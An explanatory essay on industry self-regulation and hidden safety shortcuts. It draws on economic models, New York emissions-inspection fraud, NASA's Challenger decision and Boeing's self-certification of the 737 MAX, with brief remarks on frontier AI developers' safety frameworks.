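# Industry self-regulation when safety shortcuts are hidden: aviation, other hazardous industries and AI developers

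## What is industry self-regulation, and when is a safety shortcut hidden?

Industry self-regulation means that companies, or an association representing them, set, check or enforce rules for their own conduct, with or without government backing. Most hazardous industries use some of it. Aircraft manufacturers approve parts of their own designs, chemical companies follow a code their trade association wrote, and the companies that train the most capable AI models publish their own rules for handling dangerous models. Self-regulation works only if companies do the safety work when nobody is watching, so it matters a great deal whether outsiders could find out if they stopped.

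Definitions of industry self-regulation vary. OECD's *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015), a review of 23 schemes meant to protect consumers, includes only groups of firms that agree to follow shared rules. Ogus (1997), in *Self-Regulation*, an encyclopedia entry on the law and economics of the subject, notes that the term could literally cover any standard a firm sets for itself, though lawyers usually mean some kind of collective constraint. The broader definition is more useful for safety, because a company's internal rules are sometimes the only ones.

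### The main forms

The simplest case of self-regulation is a single company's internal policy. An airline may train its pilots for longer than the law requires. An AI developer may publish a safety framework, which Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) describe in *Safety cases for frontier AI* as an organization-level policy for managing the risks of its systems. The company can change such a policy whenever it likes, unless a law or contract prevents it. Governments sometimes push companies to write such policies, a strategy that Coglianese (2020) discusses as "meta-regulation" in *Regulatory Abdication in Practice*.

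An association's code binds several companies at once, and it can later become law. The Toy Industry Association wrote the world's first toy safety standard in 1976, and the US Consumer Product Safety Commission made it mandatory in 2012.

Other industries write their own rules under government oversight. In Australia, the main telecommunications association, the Communications Alliance, takes the lead in drafting codes for phone and internet companies. The communications regulator registers a code only after the industry has consulted the public, consumer representatives and the competition authority.

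Under delegated certification, a regulator lets a manufacturer's own employees approve parts of a product on the regulator's behalf. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did this with Boeing's 737 MAX. MPR News' *Not just airplanes* reported in 2019 that similar arrangements exist elsewhere in the US government. Railroads certify their own conductors and engineers, and owners of offshore oil rigs carry out their own annual certifications.

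Ogus ranks self-regulatory schemes on two scales, their independence from government and the legal force of their rules. A rule may be formally binding, it may be the presumed way to comply unless a company can show it met the goal by other means, or it may carry no sanction beyond the disapproval of colleagues. A scheme's place on one scale does not determine its place on the other. A delegated approval, for example, has the full force of law even though the company pays the person who signs it.

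### The case for it

Defenders of self-regulation usually begin by pointing out that people who design a product know more about it than officials do. Ogus argues that this lowers the cost of writing sensible rules and of checking whether companies follow them. Industry bodies also work less formally than public agencies, so they can amend a rule faster when the technology changes. And the industry pays for the regulation instead of taxpayers.

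Self-regulation also reduces the number of staff a regulator needs. The FAA's acting director told Congress in 2019 that the agency would need nearly $2 billion and 10,000 new employees to stop relying on manufacturers for certification tests. This estimate came from the agency whose arrangement was being criticized, and it covers ending the practice completely, so it is of little use for estimating what a few hundred more inspectors would cost or find.

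An industry association can also have a self-interested reason to police its members. Where buyers cannot judge quality before they pay, one careless company can damage the reputation of all the others. Ogus reports that this line of theory predicts self-regulation should survive where the association can monitor members cheaply, where there are few local markets and where customers move easily between suppliers. The first condition fails when safety shortcuts are hidden, because monitoring is then no longer cheap.

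The Government Accountability Office, the federal government's watchdog, criticized the FAA's practice of delegation as far back as the 1990s. Peter Van Doren of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told NPR that delegation went largely unnoticed for so long "because it was working." But hidden failures also go unnoticed, so the lack of attention may not show that delegation worked.

### The case against it

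Most critiques of self-regulation begin with conflict of interest. Regulators sometimes end up serving the industry they oversee, which is called capture, and Ogus quotes the economist John Kay's remark that under self-regulation "regulatory capture is there from the outset." The evidence Ogus collects for this is mostly about money. Studies of lawyers, dentists and eyeglass suppliers found that bodies with the power to license their own profession used it to keep out rivals and raise incomes. Those bodies may even set quality standards higher than customers would choose to pay for. Skipping safety work lowers quality instead, so this evidence shows that self-regulators serve their own interests, but not that they neglect safety.

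Free riding bears on safety more directly. edie's *The role of self-regulation* describes two kinds: some companies refuse to join a scheme, and others join but only feign compliance. Companies that stay out are easy to identify, but a company that feigns compliance gets the benefits of membership, and outsiders need evidence of what happens inside it to catch it. The OECD adds that associations may have to weaken a code to win enough support for it.

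Self-regulation can also delay binding rules. In 2010 the US Federal Communications Commission proposed rules against unexpectedly large mobile phone bills. The wireless industry revised its own code, and the commission put its rules on hold while reserving the right to act if companies did not comply. Customers got warnings about their usage sooner than a full rulemaking might have delivered them, and the industry avoided a binding rule, at least for the time being, so it is hard to say which side gained more. Ogus notes that self-regulators in advertising and commodity trading became aggressive only when they thought a public agency might step in. This suggests that self-regulators may have less reason to be strict once their scheme has removed that threat.

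None of this settles whether self-regulation works in general. Gunningham and Rees (1997) argue in *Industry self-regulation* that self-regulation can be effective and efficient in at least some contexts. The OECD's cases look encouraging, but nobody had independently evaluated most of them, and the collection leaves out areas where self-regulation had failed.

### What makes a shortcut hidden

A hidden shortcut is safety work that a company leaves out, weakens or misreports in a way that outsiders cannot observe with reasonable effort and expense before harm occurs. A shortcut that an investigator later pieces together from wreckage was still hidden on the day the plane took off. Whether a shortcut is hidden also depends on who is looking, since an inspector with a right of entry may see much of an airline's maintenance shop while a passenger sees none of it.

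People often call a shortcut hidden when nobody has looked for it. British payday lenders, who make small short-term loans, adopted a set of industry standards in 2012. A government department surveyed their customers in May and June 2013 and found that the lenders were not fully keeping to them. Thousands of borrowers already had the evidence and a questionnaire was enough to collect it, so the breaches were not hidden under the definition above.

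Sometimes an outsider could find evidence of a shortcut, but the search would cost too much. Van Doren, writing for the Cato Institute, argues that a public agency staffed to second-guess every design decision would be prohibitively expensive. That is probably true of reviewing every decision, but a regulator could examine one in fifty, picked at random, for a fiftieth of the price, and the company still wouldn't know which one it would pick. How hidden such a shortcut is therefore depends partly on the regulator's budget and how cleverly the regulator spends it.

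Money does not help outsiders find a safety shortcut if the evidence exists only inside the company. In *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, a study of whether airlines compete on safety, Savage observes that information about staff training and maintenance procedures is generally not available to passengers. Hiring more analysts to read public accident statistics would not reveal whether an airline had quietly shortened its simulator sessions. Outsiders would find out only if someone gained access to the company, an employee talked, or the law required the company to keep records and hand them over. Even a legal right to the records would not provide results from a test the company never ran.

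The company itself may not know it has taken a shortcut. Savage separates deliberate cheating, in which an airline saves on prevention and keeps charging the normal fare, from what he calls involuntary cheating, in which inexperience or ignorance leads it to provide less safety than it believes it does. He draws on the psychologist James Reason, who compared an organization's defenses against accidents to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. A company can therefore remove a whole slice, such as a second inspection of the same repair, and go years without an accident. Its managers could answer every question honestly and still give a false picture. Threatening them with penalties for lying would not help, though a penalty for failing to check might.

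In practice, these distinctions can blur. If a regulator has no staff to inspect a company, the company may stop keeping records that nobody asks for, and after a few years the evidence no longer exists.

### Hidden is not the same as unpunished

A shortcut can be in plain view and still cost its owner very little. Two quantities are worth keeping apart. The detection probability is the chance that someone able to act on a shortcut discovers it. The expected penalty multiplies that chance by what discovery would cost the company:

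expected penalty = detection probability × cost of discovery

In a hypothetical example, a hidden shortcut has a 1 percent chance of being discovered and would then cost $100 million, so its expected penalty is $1 million. A shortcut that everybody knows about and that brings a $1 million fine has the same expected penalty. Better inspection would raise the expected penalty only for the hidden shortcut.

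Few events get more publicity than a plane crash, but the loss of customers that follows can be small and brief. Savage cites research on US airlines between 1960 and 1985 which found that an airline lost about 10 to 15 percent of one month's demand after a crash, and then passengers came back. A study of Taiwan found a larger loss, about 22 percent a month for two and a half months on average. These figures may understate the effect, since an airline may cut fares after a crash to win customers back. They also leave out the destroyed aircraft, compensation to victims and higher insurance premiums, and Savage notes that some airlines with notoriously bad records did shrink or go out of business.

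### Credence goods and rare accidents

Economists call a product a credence good if the buyer cannot judge its quality even after using it. Darby and Karni (1973) introduced the term in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*. Dulleck and Kerschbamer, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, illustrate the other categories with everyday examples. Petrol is an ordinary good, because everyone knows what it is and where to get it. Clothes are search goods, because a shopper can inspect them before paying. Wine is an experience good, because the buyer can judge it by drinking it. A car repair is a credence good, because the driver may never learn whether the mechanic did what the car needed.

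Sellers do exploit this. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) describes an experiment in which a patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 of them recommended some. Much of the field evidence in the review concerns sellers who provide or charge for too much, which is the opposite of a safety shortcut. The theory also covers shortcuts, called underprovision, such as when a mechanic replaces only the gasket on a broken cooler, so that the car runs for some days and then starts to leak again.

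The harm from a safety shortcut may take decades to appear, or may never appear. Suppose a careful airline has one fatal crash in every 10 million flights and a careless one has three (invented but plausible rates), and each flies 500,000 times a year. Over five years, the careful airline should expect 0.25 crashes and the careless one 0.75. If crashes are independent, the chance of no fatal crash in that time is about 78 percent for the careful airline and about 47 percent for the careless one. So nearly half the time, an airline three times as dangerous as its rival would have a clean five-year record, and practically all its passengers would have landed safely without learning of the danger.

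Savage classes aviation as a search good, because crashes are public knowledge and even someone who has never flown can look up an airline's history. But he also says that nobody can assess safety from a single trip, that an airline that becomes very careless may have no visible rise in crashes for several years, and that most mainstream American airlines have statistically indistinguishable safety records. Buyers can therefore check an airline's past record, but they have to take this year's maintenance on trust.

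The cause of an accident can also be unclear. *Product Safety Provision and Consumers' Information* (Marette, Bureau and Gozlan, 2000) treats product safety as a credence good when consumers cannot link an illness to a particular product they consumed. Plane crashes are easier to trace, but Savage notes that many result from such odd chains of events that passengers cannot tell whether to blame the airline or the weather.

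Balafoutas and Kerschbamer discuss two conditions, either of which can help keep sellers honest if the market meets certain other requirements. One is verifiability, which means that the buyer can check what the seller did. The other is liability, which in their model means that the seller cannot get away with a cheap service when the customer needs a better one, so it prevents underprovision almost by definition. In practice, a court can act after the harm even if nobody could see the safety shortcut before, but only if it can trace the cause and the company still has money. Savage describes an airline close to bankruptcy that saves on prevention now and counts on insolvency to shield it from the cost of a crash later.

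## Why do hidden shortcuts pay, and why do they grow?

A company that cares only about money will take a hidden shortcut if the saving is larger than what it expects to lose. It could lose money because someone discovers the shortcut, or because the shortcut causes an accident. So the shortcut pays when:

saving > expected penalty + (added accident risk × company's own accident loss)

The last term leaves out much of the harm. A plane crash or a chemical leak also hurts passengers, neighbors and rivals, and the company pays for that harm only as far as courts, insurers and customers make it. The expected penalty has to make up the difference.

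### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A manufacturer can save $10 million by skipping a set of tests. There is a 2 percent chance that someone finds out, which would cost the company $100 million. Skipping the tests also adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a serious accident. Such an accident would cost the company $2 billion and society as a whole, including the company, $20 billion.

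The company's expected penalty is $2 million, and its expected accident loss is another $2 million. The shortcut saves $10 million at an expected cost to the company of $4 million, so it pays. The added accident risk has an expected cost to society of $20 million, twice what the company saves.

Suppose the regulator hires more inspectors and raises the detection probability to 10 percent. The expected penalty is now $10 million. With the $2 million accident risk included, the shortcut costs the company $12 million and saves it $10 million, so the company does the tests. The regulator could instead leave detection at 2 percent and raise the penalty above $400 million. The expected penalty would then exceed $8 million, which is what the shortcut saves the company after subtracting the accident risk.

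The two approaches deter equally well in theory if the company can pay the larger penalty, and larger penalties need fewer inspectors. But if this company were worth $300 million, no fine could deter it at 2 percent detection, because even a penalty that took everything it owned would have an expected value of only $6 million, and the risk of a ruinous accident would add just $0.3 million.

### What a rival's shortcut changes

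Now suppose a rival skips the tests first, delivers sooner and takes orders that would have earned the honest company $5 million. If the honest company also skips the tests, it saves $10 million and wins back the $5 million. This $15 million gain exceeds the expected cost of $12 million, so a 10 percent chance of detection no longer deters it. The regulator would have to raise that chance above 13 percent.

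The rival may have reasoned the same way, since it stood to win those orders. But once both companies skip the tests, the orders go back to where they were. Each company then saves $10 million but faces an expected cost of $12 million, so it is $2 million worse off than if both had done the tests. Neither wants to resume testing alone, because it would lose $5 million in orders, which is more than the $2 million it loses by skipping the tests. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and models of an AI race contain a similar trap. Both companies would gain from an inspector strict enough to stop them both from skipping tests, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

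### Do more competitors mean more cheating?

Car inspections are a good test of this because thousands of garages do the same job under the same rules. New York State licensed private garages to check whether cars met pollution standards, and it fixed the price of the test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Garages couldn't compete on price, but they could attract customers by making the test easier to pass. They could also earn more from a customer's service and repairs than from the test fee. Service and repairs on a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example, cost more than $2,200 a year, and about half of what garages charge for repairs is typically gross profit.

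In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied 28,001,355 of these tests, which 11,423 facilities carried out between 2007 and 2010. They found that owners whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same facility the following year. After adjusting for mileage, make and model, age and neighborhood, they also found that each extra rival within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, was associated with a pass rate 0.089 percentage points higher. Only about 7 cars in 100 failed, so this amounts to one more pass for roughly every 80 failures.

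Garages might cluster in places where people look after their cars, so higher pass rates there do not prove cheating. Bennett and colleagues therefore looked at 442 facilities that inspected only their own fleets, such as police departments, universities and utilities. These facilities had no outside customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby.

They also compared cars subject to different testing rules. A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the error codes stored in the car's computer, but this also resets several indicators that recover only after a good deal of driving. The rules allowed two unset indicators on cars from model years 1996 to 2000 and only one on newer cars, so hiding faults this way was harder on newer cars. Each extra rival garage raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect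 on that of the newer cars. This suggests cheating, although older cars also fail more often, which gives a lenient garage more failures to turn into passes.

New garages responded to competition most strongly. They had good reason to fear losing customers, since 40 percent of them stopped inspecting within a year. With no rival nearby, their pass rate was about one percentage point lower than that of established garages. But each additional rival raised their pass rate by 0.22 percentage points more than it did for established garages. Competition had no clear effect on pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.

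The state did enforce its rules. In 2010 it carried out nearly 7,000 audits, some of them undercover, revoked 66 inspection licenses and suspended 109. Those 175 sanctions amount to about 1.5 for every 100 facilities in the study. The chance that the state caught any one false pass must have been far lower, because a garage may test hundreds of cars a year.

Bennett and colleagues estimate that nearby competition produced at least 39,000 extra passes in four years, or about 2 percent of the roughly 2 million failures. Earlier studies of an older tailpipe test, in California, Mexico and New York, estimated that 20 to 50 percent of cars that should have failed passed fraudulently. If the newer test had a similar amount of fraud, most of it did not depend on having a rival within two blocks. But owners can drive much farther than two blocks to find an easy test, so few garages were free of competition.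 Bennett and colleagues also warn that they cannot firmly establish causation, because garages choose where to open.

The bigger problem with applying these results to aviation is that a car owner usually wants a lenient inspector, but a passenger does not want the airline to skip maintenance. A garage can attract customers by being lenient, whereas an airline that skips maintenance can gain customers only through lower fares or better schedules. The New York results are therefore better evidence about inspectors chosen by the party they inspect than about manufacturers.

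Research on carmakers comes a little closer. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study that linked fiercer competition to more cheating. The study measured competition by each company's market share and by the number of similar models a buyer could choose. But this cheating also involved pollution, which mostly harms people other than the buyer.

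### Would an industry body expose its own members?

If every company would be better off under a strict inspector, they could create one through their trade association. The association would then need a reason to look for cheats and publish its findings.

*A Repeated Game of Self Regulation* (Núñez Errázuriz, 2000) models an industry body that deals with the same customers year after year. The body decides how hard to look for fraud, and a member then decides how much to cheat. Customers see neither decision and learn about fraud only if a case becomes public. They then take their business elsewhere, forever or for a fixed number of years, depending on the version of the model.

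Under these assumptions the body always covers up the fraud it finds. If it exposes a member, it is certain to lose customers, whereas if it keeps quiet it loses them only if the news leaks. The body therefore has a reason to prevent fraud only if leaks are possible. In the simplest version of the model, being strict is worthwhile only if:

yearly cost of being strict < R × γδ(p_lax − p_strict) / (1 − δ(1 − γ × p_lax))

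R is the extra yearly profit from a good reputation. γ is the chance that a fraud the body has found leaks to the public, and δ is the value the body puts on a dollar next year compared with a dollar now. The two p terms are the yearly chances that the body finds a fraud when it is lax and when it is strict.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that R is $100 million, δ is 0.9, and the body finds a fraud in 50 percent of years if it is lax and 20 percent if it is strict. Being strict is then worth up to about $18.6 million a year to the body if the chance of a leak is 10 percent, $2.6 million if it is 1 percent, and nothing if it is zero.

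In the model, a lax body finds more fraud than a strict one. A strict body looks harder, but it also deters its members, so there is less to find. This result holds only if deterrence reduces the number of cases found by more than looking harder increases it. If looking harder mainly turns up more cases, each of which could leak, the body does best not to look at all.

Even when the condition holds, the industry can get stuck in a bad outcome. If customers expect fraud, they pay less from the start, so the body has no good reputation to protect and no reason to look for fraud. The body would do better if it could convince customers that it won't hide anything, for example by opening its books to a public agency. Núñez Errázuriz suggests this kind of commitment but leaves open whether customers would believe it.

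*Can self regulation work?* (Nunez, 2007), a later paper by the same economist, studies when a self-regulatory body benefits from exposing fraud by its members. The body benefits only if customers take the exposure as a good sign about the body. But this makes the threat of exposure credible, which gives a member who has cheated a reason to bribe the body to keep quiet. Even when the body takes bribes, there is more checking and less fraud than with no self-regulation. This is probably because the body has to find fraud before it can charge for hiding it, and because paying bribes makes fraud less profitable.

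Public regulation can strengthen the body's incentive to look for fraud. Núñez Errázuriz considers a regulator that reads the body's internal reports and interviews its staff. The regulator finds no new fraud this way, but it makes leaks more likely, so the body looks harder if that leaves fewer cases to leak. The body might even welcome such a regulator, because customers would have more reason to believe that little fraud occurred in a year when none came to light.

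A regulator can also search for fraud itself. In the model, this always reduces fraud if the body was not already searching, and the body may start searching too. If the body was already searching, the effect is uncertain, because the regulator deters some of the fraud that the body would have deterred, and the body may then search less. Fraud rises in some constructed cases, though Núñez Errázuriz considers that unlikely.

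These results are theoretical and would be hard to test, because a body that reports no fraud may have honest members or may not have looked. They also assume that the body cares only about income. Engineers on a safety committee may care about accidents for other reasons, in which case they would behave better than the model predicts.

### How NASA came to accept damaged boosters

A mechanic who erases error codes to pass a faulty car knows that he is cheating. The sociologist Diane Vaughan expected to find similarly deliberate wrongdoing when she began studying the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she recalls that the official report seemed to describe "amoral, calculating managers who threw caution to the wind."

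NASA had won funding for the shuttle by promising Congress frequent flights that would largely pay for themselves, so it needed to keep launching. The evening before the fatal Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, warned that cold weather might stop the boosters' rubber O-ring seals from working.

Vaughan examined records that included more than 200,000 documents from NASA and its contractors. *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* reports that the managers had not broken NASA's rules. The rules allowed the actions that a presidential commission had identified as violations. She concluded that the disaster resulted from a mistake that had taken years to develop, not from misconduct.

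Engineers did not expect this kind of damage in flight when they designed the boosters, but some boosters came back with it. At first the engineers treated each case as a heightened risk, looked for the cause and fixed it. They ran tests and calculations until they were satisfied that the boosters could tolerate the damage, then recommended flying again. Most flights had no such damage, and when it recurred, it seemed to have a different local cause. The engineers judged each new case against the damage they had already accepted, so the limit of what they would accept kept moving. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to treat a departure from its safety rules as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong.

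The pressure to launch mattered in this account too, but it did not make people knowingly choose money over safety. The engineers knew that the boosters worked but did not fully understand why. Finding out would have meant halting flights for a long time, and worries about cost and schedule discouraged them from doing so. They followed every procedure, and this reassured them that their conclusions were right.

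NASA had reviewers whose job was to challenge these conclusions, but the shuttle had 60 million parts, so they depended on briefings from the engineers who had done the analysis and could challenge only what those engineers presented. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, meaning that the way an organization divides up its work keeps people from seeing what others are doing, even if nobody hides anything.

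On the evening before the launch, 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida discussed the cold by telephone. Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting, but they had prepared their charts in a hurry, and NASA managers found mistakes and criticized the charts harshly. Thiokol's representatives then left the line to talk among themselves, and their senior managers overruled the engineers. The people in Alabama and Florida did not know that the engineers still objected, and the engineers did not know that people elsewhere expected NASA to call off the launch.

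The evidence for stopping already existed. After the disaster, two investigators plotted temperature against booster damage for all the earlier launches and found a clear link between cold and damage. The engineers had the same data but had not drawn that chart. All but one of them left the discussion expecting more booster damage but not a catastrophe.

### Why a clean record is weak evidence

A practice that causes an accident once in 1,000 uses has about a 95 percent chance (0.999^50) of getting through 50 uses without one. A perfectly safe practice would get through 50 uses every time, so 50 clean uses are weak evidence that a practice is safe. An engineer who began by thinking that a practice was equally likely to be either kind should now put the chance that it is perfectly safe at about 51 percent. She would need around 3,000 clean uses in a row to be 95 percent confident that it causes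 an accident less than once in 1,000 uses.

People often draw a much stronger conclusion from past success. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) lists the false assurance it gives among the causes that recur in studies of organizational failure. This affects even companies that calculate their expected losses. In the worked example, a company that faced a 9 percent detection probability and understood the accident risk would expect to lose $11 million by skipping the tests, so it would do them. If 50 uses without an accident had persuaded it that there was no accident risk, it would expect to lose only $9 million and would skip them.

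It also helps explain why shortcuts grow. Suppose a company takes a shortcut that doubles in risk after every 50 uses without an accident, from 0.1 percent per use to 0.2, 0.4 and then 0.8 percent. The company has about a 47 percent chance of completing all 200 uses without an accident, even though each of the last 50 is eight times as dangerous as each of the first 50. If many companies did this, almost half would have a perfect record, which they could cite as a reason to go further.

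But NASA's record was not perfect, because its boosters kept coming back damaged. That damage revealed far more about the risk than the absence of a crash did, and an organization that counts only disasters ignores this evidence. The calculation also assumes that conditions stay the same. The Challenger launched in colder weather than any earlier flight, so no number of earlier flights could have shown that the launch was safe.

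### Are managers amoral calculators?

The deterrence condition describes what researchers call an amoral calculator, a manager who breaks the rules whenever the benefit is greater than the expected penalty. Vaughan argues against relying on this model, but she also reports the best-known evidence for it. Executives who fixed prices for heavy electrical equipment admitted knowing that it was illegal and harmful. By her account, Ford compared the cost of redesigning the Pinto, which had a dangerous flaw, with the cost of the expected accidents. It valued each life at $200,000 and kept making the car.

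Other studies found little evidence that people calculate before they break the rules. A review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two. Interviews with managers suggested that most do not think about deterrence. A study that followed white-collar offenders for more than ten years found no sign that prison had made them less likely to offend again. However, surveys that presented people with imaginary corporate crimes found some deterrence in some situations.

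This evidence has gaps too. Public bodies rarely have competitors that can take their customers, so they may behave differently from companies. A study of people who went to prison leaves out everyone the threat of prison deterred. And as Vaughan points out, the surveys stated that an act was illegal and what people could gain or lose by it, information people seldom get at work.

The New York garages seem to have acted more on calculation. They were more lenient when they had more rivals, and competition made little difference where customers were unlikely to leave or cheating was harder. But Bennett and colleagues note that the inspectors earned mostly hourly wages, so they personally gained little from a false pass. Earlier research found that inspectors who changed jobs adopted the pass rate of their new garage. Owners may therefore have calculated that leniency was profitable, while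 inspectors followed those around them. Vaughan sees something similar in the price-fixing case, where the executives knew they were breaking the law but considered it normal in their industry.

Vaughan's account also has limits. Managers can follow every rule and still weigh the schedule against the danger, so the absence of violations does not show that nobody at NASA or Thiokol did so. Challenger is also a single case, which she studied because it ended in disaster. Barkett and colleagues find the same pattern at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and at Boeing. But organizations that drift and then correct themselves do not produce famous accident reports, so cases like these cannot show how often the pattern ends in failure, as Barkett and colleagues acknowledge.

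### What would prevent each kind of shortcut?

If managers weigh the costs and benefits of a shortcut before taking it, a regulator can change those costs and benefits. It can inspect more often, raise penalties or make companies pay for more of the harm they cause. It can also make safety work cheaper, so that skipping it saves less. Bennett and colleagues suggest concentrating enforcement where competition is strongest. They also point out that fixed prices may have left garages with fewer honest ways to compete.

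Better technology can make cheating harder, but companies may adapt. New York's computer-based test was harder to manipulate than the tailpipe test it replaced. Garages elsewhere responded by connecting the equipment to a fault-free car of the same make and model, and in Atlanta they passed 1,400 faulty cars this way in five months.

Penalties do much less to prevent normalized deviance, because people who believe they are following the rules do not expect a penalty. Vaughan wants to hold people responsible for the harm they cause, but she argues that if an organization fires a manager and changes nothing else, the next one will face the same pressures and probably make the same decisions. A fine can make matters worse by leaving the organization less money to meet the same targets.

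She proposes that regulators make top executives match their goals to their resources. A company that cuts staff, for example, might also have to lower its production target. She also recommends frequent visits by inspectors who do not share the organization's habits and may notice what its own staff no longer see. Barkett and colleagues add that safety staff should report to someone outside the chain of command that has to meet the deadline, and that anyone who raises a safety objection should get a written answer. They would also require new evidence of safety for each new system, whatever the last one's record.

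Extra procedures alone may not help. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, warn that organizations can come to treat risk management as an end in itself, so people complete the required steps without reducing the risk. Following their procedures faithfully made NASA's engineers more confident.

Frequent inspection makes sense under both accounts, since it raises the detection probability for a company that calculates and gives a company that has drifted a fresh view of its practices. Large penalties are riskier. Vaughan cites research in which a punitive approach sometimes reduced compliance, and fear of punishment could also lead employees to stop writing things down. In the worked example, suppose the regulator raises the penalty from $100 million to $400 million, but the company becomes more secretive and the detection probability falls from 2 percent to 1 percent.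 The expected penalty rises only from $2 million to $4 million, and the shortcut still pays.

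## What happened when Boeing certified its own aircraft?

Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Boeing employees had done most of the certification work on the FAA's behalf, and several of them knew of test results that cast doubt on the software involved in both crashes. There is no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

Most of what the public knows about how Boeing certified its own aircraft comes from the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which draws on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan," according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The internal emails and test records cited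 in the committee's report are better evidence than its judgments about who was to blame.

### How the FAA delegates approvals

*FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a View from the Wing blog post that defends delegation, explains the main approvals an aircraft needs before it can carry passengers. A type certificate confirms that a design meets the rules, and a production certificate confirms that the manufacturer can reliably build that design. Each finished plane then needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly.

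The FAA delegates certification mainly through a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), in which a manufacturer sets up a unit of its own employees to check designs and planes against FAA rules. When Boeing was developing the MAX, the FAA called these employees authorized representatives. Boeing paid them, but they acted for the FAA when they approved something. The FAA decides which tasks to delegate, supervises and audits the unit, and issues the type certificate itself.

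Delegation of certification work is more than 50 years old, and the FAA came to rely on it more as aircraft grew more complex and its own staff remained limited. The agency created Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) in 2005 and had it fully in place by 2009. ODA opened delegation to more tasks and more companies. It also gave the FAA a much smaller role in approving the individuals who did the work, as the Transportation Department's Inspector General warned in a report for fiscal year 2012. Manufacturers could now appoint these representatives as well as pay them.

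The FAA meant to delegate low-risk, well-understood work and keep anything new or critical to safety. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the plane, it had delegated 79 of 91. This was not unusual, since four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification work on their own aircraft in 2018.

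Congress wanted the FAA to delegate still more. Manufacturers had complained that slow approvals made it harder to compete with foreign companies, and a law of October 5, 2018 required the FAA to fully delegate every function listed in a company's approved ODA manual, unless an inspection or investigation gave it a safety reason not to. The first MAX crash came 24 days later. The law came too late to affect the MAX's certification, but it shows how little delegation worried Congress just before the crashes.

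### Why Boeing wanted to avoid simulator training

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with the A320neo, a new version of the Airbus A320. It updated the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967, instead of designing a new plane. Airlines that already flew the previous 737 could then move their pilots to the MAX with little retraining if the FAA agreed that the two planes were similar enough.

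Boeing had a direct financial stake in that decision, beyond the commercial pressure that other manufacturers also face. In December 2011 it signed a contract with Southwest Airlines that would cut the price of each MAX by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training for pilots of the previous model. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on another 191, so the clause could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

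The MAX's chief project engineer told the committee's staff that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective." In 2013 an engineer proposed a backup airspeed indicator that Boeing had already fitted to its 787. Managers rejected it because of the cost and because it might have led to simulator training. In July 2014 Boeing announced that pilots of the previous model would not need a simulator course, two years before the FAA made a provisional decision.

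In 2012 Boeing also cut 2,000 hours of work from the tests that check whether changes to the plane's electronics have broken anything. The committee does not establish that this work would have revealed the fault behind the crashes, so the cut is weaker evidence of a dangerous shortcut than what happened to the flight-control software.

### How the flight-control software changed

The MAX's engines were larger than those of the previous 737 and sat in a different position on the wing, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the plane's nose pointed too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS automatically moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

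Two sensors measured this angle, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly reported a steep angle, MCAS would push down the nose of a plane that was flying normally. Boeing relied on the pilots to recognize and correct the problem.

In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to this problem in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic." FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond to such a condition within four seconds. One pilot's reaction does not show how often airline pilots would fail, but because a test pilot took more than twice the assumed time, Boeing had good reason to test the assumption on more people.

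Boeing engineers recorded the result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorized representatives knew about it. The committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA, the airlines or their pilots. Boeing said it had not been required to share the documents, and the committee agreed.

In June 2013, Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS to people outside the company. The minutes recorded a concern that presenting it as a new function could bring "a greater certification and training impact." The employees planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system, and an authorized representative agreed. The committee found no evidence that the representative told the FAA the reason for this choice. FAA specialists may therefore have known that MCAS existed without knowing that Boeing was playing down its novelty.

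An authorized representative asked in December 2015 whether the failure of one sensor could affect MCAS. The answer was yes, but Boeing kept the design.

In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds to meet the FAA's requirements for how a plane behaves close to stalling. The stabilizer has to move farther at low speeds to have the same effect, so Boeing increased how far MCAS could move it each time it activated, from about 0.6 degrees to up to 2.5 degrees.

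Two senior managers approved the change. One of them, the chief project engineer, later told the committee's staff that he had not known at the time that MCAS relied on a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to it. He said he had relied on the program's engineers, none of whom reported to him. Vaughan found something similar at NASA, where senior people also depended on what others chose to present.

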